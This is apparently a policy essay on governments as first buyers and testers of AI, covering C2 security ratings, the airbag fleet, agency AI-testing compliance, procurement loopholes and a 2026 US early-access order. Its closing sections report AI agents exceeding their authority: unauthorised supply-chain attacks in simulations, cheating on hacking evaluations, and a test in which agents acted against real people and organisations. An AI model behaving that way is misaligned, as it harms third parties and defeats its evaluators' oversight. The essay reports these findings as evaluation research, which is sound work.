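The government then lowered its aim. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors had completed only 30 evaluations of any class by the end of 1992, but they completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995, so the policy seems to have worked, but late. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and agencies could then hardly buy one that had not been evaluated.

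Evaluation was difficult even at this modest level. An early draft of the Orange Book named IBM's RACF, a security product for large computers, as a likely C2 system. In 1984 RACF received only C1, probably because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the computer too much. Vendors and evaluators argued for years about what terms such as "named objects" covered. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The Orange Book required very little design documentation for C2 products, but evaluators demanded detailed documents, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers never used.

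Products could be years old by the time they passed evaluation. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but the government didn't announce the product's C2 security rating until 2 December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999).

The C2 features, including audit records and control over who can open a file, are now common in ordinary computers. This is evidence that government specifications shaped the wider market, although Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. He commented on drafts of the Orange Book and later worked on security at Microsoft, so he is well informed but not neutral.

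The effect on security was disappointing. By the late 1990s independent researchers were finding holes in commercial software, and products that had passed government evaluation resisted attack no better than others. The evaluators had checked whether a product had the required features, but an attacker can often get in through a programming mistake unrelated to those features. The National Research Council also criticised the scheme for giving vendors no credit for protection beyond the written requirements. In 2014 the American programme that had replaced the Orange Book concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

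Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. That is true of the upper security classes, which required vendors to build something their other customers didn't want, but vendors could sell the same C2 product to the government and to everyone else. A purchasing rule for AI would face the same limit. A vendor might readily add an audit log for every customer, but it is unlikely to redesign its main model for one government.

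Other countries also objected to a scheme that was open only to American vendors, and created their own schemes. Companies had to go through evaluation twice until governments agreed on common criteria at the end of the 1990s. If several countries each insisted on being the first to use an AI system, the conflict would be worse, because only one of them can be first.

### The airbag fleet

The clearest test of whether a government fleet can supply safety data came in the mid-1980s, when the US government bought cars with airbags. In October 1981 Raymond Peck, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars. He said he wanted to encourage airbags by other means, and he worked out a plan with Ford for the General Services Administration (GSA) to buy 5,000 cars with driver's airbags.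 Ford had an idle pilot plant that it was still paying for. NHTSA paid the extra cost of about $1,050 a car, or around $5 million in total.

When Ford delivered the government's airbag cars, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags, provide crash data and lead private companies to buy similar fleets (Dole 1985, *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*).

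The data came too late to influence the main decision, a new national rule requiring airbags or automatic belts. Dole signed it in July 1984, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004), and the first Ford Tempos were not due until that October. In *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), GAO also warned that the fleet was too small to give statistically significant results on deaths and injuries, but expected it to show whether manufacturers could produce airbags, whether the bags were reliable and whether drivers would accept them.

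GAO was right. Roberts (1989), *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles*, covers 6,800 federal Tempos, including later purchases, and 539 police cars that had airbags added. By March 1989 these cars had covered about 315 million miles, and airbags had inflated in 167 crashes. In those crashes, fourteen drivers had moderate or serious injuries and none had worse. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of severe injury in such crashes below about 1.8%, but the paper does not compare these cars with similar ones without airbags. The only recorded death was in a collision with a truck, at a closing speed of about 95 miles an hour, that destroyed the car before the airbag could inflate.

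Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 1993 that airbags reduced driver deaths by 16%. Detecting a reduction of that size took data from millions of privately owned cars and would have been impossible in a fleet with one death.

The fleet was much better at exposing malfunctions, which made it a useful way to spend $5 million. Two airbags inflated in parked, empty cars, and the manufacturers changed both designs. At the same rate, ten million cars would have had about 2,700 such cases, some of them probably with people inside.

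But the fleet did not reveal the fault that later caused a scandal. Passenger-side airbags killed children in minor crashes, because they inflate with great force and a small child may be sitting too close. By June 1998 NHTSA had counted 65 passengers and 40 drivers killed by airbags in low-speed crashes, and all but four of the passengers were infants or children. The government's Tempos had airbags only for the driver, and federal employees on official business rarely carry small children. Ford had known about the danger to children on the passenger side for years, but it had to be tested for, and a motor pool was the wrong place to do that.

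The drivers' deaths would have been hard to find in any trial of reasonable size. Forty deaths among 75 million vehicles is about one for every 1.9 million, and the government had about 7,300 cars. Airbags still did far more good than harm. By 2004 the government estimated that they had saved 15,000 lives.

The purchase didn't create much private demand at first, either. Ford offered the same airbag to the public for $830, and by February 1987 had sold only 749 Tempos and similar Mercury Topazes with it. The insurance institute had expected about 17,500 in 1986 alone. Sales improved a little after a push by Ford, which cut the price to $295 in May. Mercedes-Benz, whose customers were richer, had no trouble selling its airbags.

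Albaum gives Peck's efforts some credit for keeping airbags alive until the national rule took effect. This seems fair, because suppliers were losing interest and Ford gained experience making a working product. But it was the rule that brought airbags to millions of cars. In 1987 the government agreed to let a driver's airbag count towards compliance until 1993, even if the passenger had only an ordinary belt. Ford had told a Senate committee that with this change it would make close to a million such cars a year. Albaum had a stake in the story, since he had served on the institute's board while it campaigned for airbags, but the sales figures support him on this point.

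### What a first buyer of AI could change

The evidence for the demand effect is strongest for new products with few other customers. The big AI developers sell mostly to private customers, so a government's order would probably influence them as little as the Pentagon influenced chipmakers in the 1980s. Software that decides unemployment claims is closer to the integrated circuit of 1962. Its main customers are labour offices, and one large order could be enough to turn a prototype into a finished product. But many of the later buyers would also be labour offices, so private customers would gain less from the trial.

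A specification can spread with much less buying power if private buyers also find it useful. For example, a labour office could require a record of every decision and an easy way to correct one, and an insurer might want both. The Orange Book is a reason to require results, such as a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, as well as features. Governments would also be wise to check after a few years whether customers of certified products suffer less harm. Requirements, including the current federal rules on buying AI, can do little if agencies don't enforce them.

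Government purchasing has been least successful at producing safety data. Data from GSA's fleet revealed a common type of malfunction but not the rare deaths or the people most at risk, much as statistics would predict for a small trial. A government trial of AI could still be useful, since a labour office handles far more claims in a year than the fleet had crashes.

Being first can also give one vendor a lasting advantage. A company that spends a year on real claims learns which forms its software handles badly and how experienced officers settle doubtful cases. If its rivals must wait for their own trials before selling to insurers, it may have no competitors in that market. With one trial a year and one product per trial, the third company in the queue would get its results two years after the first, however good its software was.

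The American military faced a similar problem with integrated circuits and required a "second source" for each one. The original supplier had to share its design and enough know-how for another company to make an identical chip. The rule protected the military if a supplier failed, and it also spread knowledge through the industry. An AI developer would fight any demand to share its model, but a labour office could get part of the benefit by testing two or three products at once. It could also keep a protected set of old claims whose decisions experienced officers had checked, and let every vendor test its software on them under the same conditions.

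## Whether agencies carry out the tests their rules require

A government-first rule would achieve little if public bodies skipped the trial or kept no record of it. American, Canadian and European rules already require public bodies to assess some AI systems before using them. The American record is the easiest to check. In 2026, several large federal agencies had either not finished the required work on time or could not show that they had done it.

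### The American rules

In April 2025 OMB, the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The strictest parts of M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes certain uses to be high-impact, including deciding benefit applications, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. The unemployment software would be presumed high-impact if a federal agency used it, even if an officer approved every decision.

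Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency that can't see the vendor's code or data may query the system and study its output, or give the vendor test cases and get the results. The second method is reliable only if the agency withholds the correct answers from the vendor.

The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefit with the existing process, describes the data behind the system, considers the effects on privacy and civil rights, and sets dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The memorandum sets no error rate at which the official must refuse, so an agency could follow every step and still launch an inaccurate system.

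For AI they already used, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these two practices and five others: monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and a way for the public to comment. They had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

M-25-22 is supposed to get suitable terms into contracts, since a vendor may not cooperate with testing later if the agency buys a system without securing the right to test it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Otherwise each agency has to find out for itself which terms work.

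### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said no active use broke the rules |
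| NASA | Had not finished the independent review or monitoring plan for its one high-impact use |
| State | Listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled both its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no update and did not reply |

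The last row matters most because it includes the two main federal law enforcement departments. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identity by biometric matching. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department for more than 50 days, but that is a weak excuse, because agencies had been working on similar requirements since the Biden administration issued its own version in March 2024.

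Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the inventories in which 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, and more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. This much-quoted figure is not the share of systems that went untested, because the inventories were due in January, before the compliance deadline, and a system missing one field counts the same as one missing them all. Veterans Affairs, which had 215 of the 445 uses according to GovExec (2026), filled in its fields in the spring.

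A completed field doesn't prove much either, because agencies write their own entries. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's rules, complained that Veterans Affairs now gave less detail than it had in 2024 about how it protected veterans from harmful uses. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care and publishing less about it.

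Auditors can learn more by asking for the documents. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a review of five AI uses by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the US tax agency. Managers said they had checked the quality of the data in every case. One use had documents describing how they had tested it, and the other four had no testing documents. The sample is small, and the checks may well have taken place, but later buyers can't learn from tests that nobody recorded. The IRS also said it would complete impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, for the high-impact systems it was already using.

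Inventories also leave systems out. GAO found that the IRS had not listed several AI tools that, according to IRS officials, contractors were providing to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the IRS's entries lacked information on how the system would benefit the agency, so an evaluator would not know what to measure.

The Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its individual AI uses. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon counted 378 of them in February 2026. That month, the office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department had lost many of its weapons-testing staff in 2025.

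### Relabelling, pilots and waivers

Agencies can legally avoid the testing requirement in three ways, of which waivers seem to be the least used. Only an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks agencies for information about their waivers along with their inventories.

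FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. Its one example was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, although it did not class the tool as high-impact and so apparently did not need a waiver.

Relabelling a use is easier than showing that testing it would be harmful or impractical. An official who thinks that a presumed high-impact use doesn't meet the definition only has to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had done this for 110 uses, or about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Of the about 200 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and that Brookings could match with 2025 entries, 32 had lost the label, including nine law enforcement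 systems at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

Some of these changes are sensible, such as the Department of Energy's decision to relabel Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant from the British trials. The FBI's use of machine learning to sort threats at its field offices is a harder case. An agent still decides what to do about each threat, but the software may determine which one the agent sees first. Friedler would ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all, a question that is easier to answer. Her test would also cover many more systems, so it would need more people.

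The memorandum exempts pilots from all seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but it does not define a limited scale. People should be able to opt in and out of a pilot "when possible", and the agency should still apply the practices "where practicable". IRS policy likewise lets an official certify that a high-impact pilot may go ahead without one or more of the practices.

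This exemption is a serious problem for a government-first rule, under which the pilot is the main test. A federal agency could try the unemployment software on 5,000 claimants without an impact assessment or a test on old claims. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since an agency can't provide evidence from real use before any real use is allowed. But the agency can test the software on old claims and set up an appeal process before the pilot begins. A better rule would excuse a pilot only from the requirements that depend on its results.

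The three routes also overlap, because a system's official stage determines which rules apply to it. Around the deadline, Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which took them outside the requirements. If staff stopped using them, the rule worked as intended, but an inventory entry can't show whether they did. Nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were in the pilot or pre-deployment stage, so how widely the requirements apply depends heavily on how honestly agencies use these labels.

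### Canada and the European Union

Canada has required something similar for longer. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make or help make administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a risk score, and each quarter of the possible range corresponds to an impact level, from I to IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the points on a second set of questions, about precautions, gets a 15% reduction in its risk score.

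Suppose the unemployment software scores 55% of the maximum risk. That puts it at level III, where a human must make the final decision. Enough points for precautions would lower the score to about 47%, which is level II, where the software may decide alone. The department answers the questions itself, so if it rates its own consultations and data checks generously, it could remove the most important safeguard.

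Canadian departments are supposed to publish their assessments, but they have published far fewer assessments than they have AI systems in use. The gap overstates non-compliance, because the directive does not cover AI that plays no part in administrative decisions, such as translation tools. As with the American inventories, outsiders can't easily tell which of the missing systems should have been included.

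The EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to do most of the testing. A public body that uses one must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and register its use. It must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Before first use, the body must write a fundamental rights impact assessment describing who will be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if that happens. It must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results. Because the assessment is a forecast, a labour office could complete it without running any claims through the software.

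Nobody can yet say whether European public bodies will comply. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as deciding who is entitled to benefits. Systems meant for public authorities that are on the market by then have until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly.

### Purchases that bypass review

All these rules assume that someone notices when a public body acquires an AI system. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who dealt with technology or purchasing in seven American cities. A full purchase there goes through a public request for proposals, scoring by a committee and a negotiated contract, and cities have begun adding questions about AI to these steps. But staff can get AI in several other ways:

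- They can use a free service or pay for a cheap one with a city purchasing card, because purchases below a certain price need no review. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5.
- They can accept a donation. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for nothing.
- They can "piggyback" on another government's contract, usually without negotiating new terms.
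- They can do nothing at all while a vendor adds AI features to software the city already has. Some cities struggled to switch such features off.

As at the Pentagon, price is a poor guide to risk, and pilots are particularly likely to escape checks because they are small. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes a city that used cameras and AI to record parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The study covered a single square, so it cost too little to require the full purchasing process. In another case, officials bought case management software for welfare claims without realising that AI would choose the order in which caseworkers saw the claims. They had not planned to buy AI, so they never started the checks for it.

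Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI by these informal routes. Their interviews can't establish that, because the researchers didn't count purchases and found the cities through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large ones. The interviews are much better evidence that the loopholes exist. Some cities had closed them. Three had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free tools, and one of these ran the review through the purchasing system its staff already had to use.

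Even a city that follows the full process may be unable to test a system before committing to it. Vendors often keep their systems behind a paywall until the city has signed a contract, and in three cases, after harm appeared, employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. Vendors also refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or called basic performance information proprietary. After one city bought a gunshot detector, the vendor provided no evaluation of how well it worked and no advice on how to evaluate it, so staff had to devise their own measures.

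### Can buyers regulate by contract?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, argues that public buyers are the wrong people to regulate AI through their contracts. They lack the technical skill to set and check requirements, and they are not independent, because they work for the organisation that wants the system.

The evidence on skill supports him. One privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but didn't know what a good answer would be. Zick and colleagues spoke to officials who had seen purchasing checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, and concluded that a checklist helps experts remember things but can't make anyone an expert. They also asked researchers at a Harvard computing laboratory to find ways round a World Economic Forum checklist while obeying its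 wording. The researchers found many, mostly by reading the requirements narrowly. For example, a vendor could list the age and sex of the patients in its training data without saying how many had weak immune systems, and a buyer might not think to ask.

The Canadian directive requires departments to test for "unintended data biases", and a vendor might offer equal accuracy for two groups as proof that its software is unbiased. Suppose the unemployment software makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 claims for both citizens and immigrants. If 90 of the citizens' mistakes are wrongful payments and 90 of the immigrants' are wrongful refusals, the software treats immigrants far worse despite being equally accurate for both groups. Someone with a little statistical training would immediately check which kinds of mistakes each group receives, but a purchasing officer could easily accept the vendor's figure.

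Shared testing teams are a good way to address the shortage of skill. Every labour office needs to ask similar questions about claims software, so a few specialists could write the test once and run it for all of them. A team acting for fifty offices could also demand information that a vendor would refuse to give a single office. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted someone to vet AI systems for them. Some of the governments that Zick and colleagues studied already have expert units, and the best of these build evaluation tools for other agencies.

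Those units have had trouble getting agencies to come to them, however, and they kept up with the work partly because governments were buying only a few AI systems a year. A team that could test 20 systems a year would need about 22 years to test the 445 high-impact uses in the American inventories. Many of those uses are probably similar enough to test together, and some are not yet in operation, but the team would still have to be large. American agencies have been moving away from that kind of staffing. Brookings counted only 160 federal advertisements for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026.

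A shared team also needs the power to block a purchase. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, AI purchases required reviewers' approval. When a vendor refused to disclose how well its model performed, the official in charge rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

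## Early government access to AI models in the United States in 2026

Since June 2026, developers of the most capable AI models have been able to show them to American security agencies before releasing them to chosen organisations and then to the public. This order resembles a government-first rule, but the purpose is different. Officials want to know how well a model can hack, and they want operators of critical infrastructure to fix their weak points before attackers get the same tool.

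### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision but must consult other officials.

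The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. The order sets no minimum length for the government's early access or for the gap between the partners' access and the public's.

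One clause states that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new AI models, but officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for 60 days or let it leak.

The benchmark covers only hacking. If a vendor built the unemployment software on a covered model, the review would show how well that model breaks into networks, but not how often the software refuses eligible claimants.

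The scheme also benefits its first users, unlike a captive trial, in which people such as claimants at a labour office take a risk that makes later customers safer. A bank that gets a new model two weeks early can search its own systems for flaws, so it is better off than a bank that has to wait. The main question of fairness is therefore who gets left out. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but a small hospital without security staff can't do much with two weeks' notice.

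### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a preview version on a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In May, an early draft of the order gave developers a 90-day window for checking in with the government, according to Gizmodo. The signed order reduced this to a maximum of 30 days.

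On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that this removed the public's access to both. Export controls normally restrict supplying a product to foreigners. Americans presumably lost access too because an online service can't easily keep every foreigner out.

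Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI announced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but released them only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also argued that this kind of vetting shouldn't become the long-term default, according to Quartz (2026). On 8 July, when the partners had had exclusive access for about 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed that month.

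Accounts of the preview differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that officials only received a list. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the government selected the users. Records that emerged in a lawsuit that autumn suggest that the government's role was somewhere between the two.

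### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies went to Washington to review it. Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

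There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular score. These risks are a weaker reason to hide the rules on how long a review lasts, who sees the model and how a company can object to a decision. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework.

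Secrecy may also help large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that only large companies have read the rules, so a start-up planning a powerful model can't tell whether to allow a month for review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt open models, whose weights anyone can download.

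That exemption would limit how long the review can protect anyone. In July the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers can within months download a model roughly as capable as a reviewed one, but without the safeguards its developer added. The review still gives defenders a short head start.

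Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

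On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that officials had to provide, which lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

| Record | Date in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 pages |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 pages |
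| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners were cleared for early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages |

In the index, officials justified withholding the 28 messages on the grounds that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House. Apparently, developers proposed customers and officials cleared them, which gave officials more control than receiving a list but less than choosing the partners themselves. The earliest message dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished the rules for doing so.

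The government cited only the May draft when asked for records of its legal authority for the framework. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied on exemptions for commercial secrets and internal advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments as of early November.

### Is it a licence?

The order's text and its use in 2026 give different answers when compared with the four parts of a government-first rule.

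| Part | Under the order | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Real use inside a public institution | Possible, but not required | Federal offices got GPT-5.6 for ordinary work only after its launch |
| Obligation to go first | No | Strong pressure on developers after the export controls |
| Measurement of harm | Partly: hacking ability only | No published results |
| Wider approval depends on the result | No | Apparently yes for GPT-5.6, unclear for later models |

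The administration describes the scheme as voluntary cooperation on security, and the order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". In June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) also described the scheme as voluntary, giving the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the government's steps together amounted to de facto licensing, though no single step created a licence. The government forced one company's models off the market, asked a second company to hold back its own and then told the second company when it could go ahead. Conner also says the export controls starkly contradict the clause on licensing. That goes too far, because the clause limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, and the Commerce Department's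 export powers come from elsewhere. He is more convincing when he argues that a company that has just watched the government take a rival's product off the market will find it hard to refuse a request.

No developer is known to have refused and released a covered model anyway, which would be the best test of whether the scheme is voluntary. OpenAI's announcement shows that it changed its plans at the government's request, but not what would have happened if it had refused. It is also unclear whether the export controls were a warning to other companies, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. Conner concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

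The next major release fits the licensing account less well. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company had already slowed the release for more safety testing, after deciding that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got it early so that they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to stage the release. The government may also have been involved, since it was still sending developers lists of cleared partners two weeks later.

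By December OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. The index ends in September, so it can't show whether officials cleared anyone for early access to that model.

Many critics want a stronger legal basis for the review rather than no review. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He describes a hypothetical president who secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not check while the list of partners is secret. Courts could also settle disputes under a statute, whereas the order gives companies no rights to enforce.

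The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the order so that the public doesn't have to take AI safety on "institutional faith". Others would give the work to independent assessors. Publishing more would be a sensible start, since it needs no new law. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Today's models are much better at hacking, so officials would have to leave out more detail, but they could still publish the length of each review, the type of tests and the overall result.

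### What government testers have found

The American government has published very little about what it finds in unreleased models. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, published a joint assessment with the UK institute in 2026, but it covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found it worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.

British results better show what a government tester can learn. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in, so a model had to find its own. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which the American government had held back in June, never did.

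*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If each run had the same independent chance of success, that chance is above 78% with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to the network tested, because other companies' networks will have different weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, which seems right given how far the models had advanced since April.

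Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It lists three reasons why a real attack would be harder: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The setup error is a flaw in the test, but switching off the safeguards was reasonable because it shows what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model.

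The safeguards do make a difference to the public version. OpenAI reported that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that refusal rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky, but it shows why a tester needs to measure the model both with and without safeguards.

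*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, reported a less alarming result. The model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "elite" ones. The two findings are compatible because breaking into a company network and defeating the best-protected individual products are different tasks. A government that ran only one of these tests could easily misjudge the model's abilities.

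### Timing

The institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, 89 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. It may have told OpenAI or the British government about them much earlier, but a hospital deciding in September whether to spend more on security couldn't have used them.

In August, before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out "critical" ability in Astra. Under OpenAI's policy, this includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The British test therefore mostly confirmed OpenAI's warning. Independent confirmation is still valuable, because a company that sells a model has reasons to play down its dangers and sometimes to exaggerate its power.

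At the launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results are compatible, because a model may behave better in most work and worse in one kind of situation. The institute reported its finding 25 days after the launch, so a tester with the full 30 days of early access might have found this before release.

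A hurried review may underestimate a model's capabilities. The institute found that models looked more capable when it raised the usual limits on computing power. It also found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. A high score may mean that the model exploited a fault in the test, and someone has to read the records to find out.

Testing can cause harm. During one of the institute's routine hacking evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, described on 1 October how it had made its test systems more secure, and on 23 October published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. The American review carries similar risks because officials there also handle models with their most dangerous abilities intact, and the public might not hear about it if something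 went wrong.

### Use inside government

None of these laboratory tests shows what happens when officials use a model in their work. The UK government tried this separately in a month of weekly sessions, described in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, in which staff from nine government organisations used AI to search their published code for flaws. They reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that they have since fixed, and spent £13,000 on using the models, or about £32 per finding. One flaw could have let an outsider run their own code on a government system by posting a specially written comment.

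The £32 figure leaves out staff time, and some of the flaws were already known and under control. The published account gives no count of false alarms, so another department can't tell how much checking it would need to do. Even so, the trial was cheap and put few people at risk, because the code was already public.

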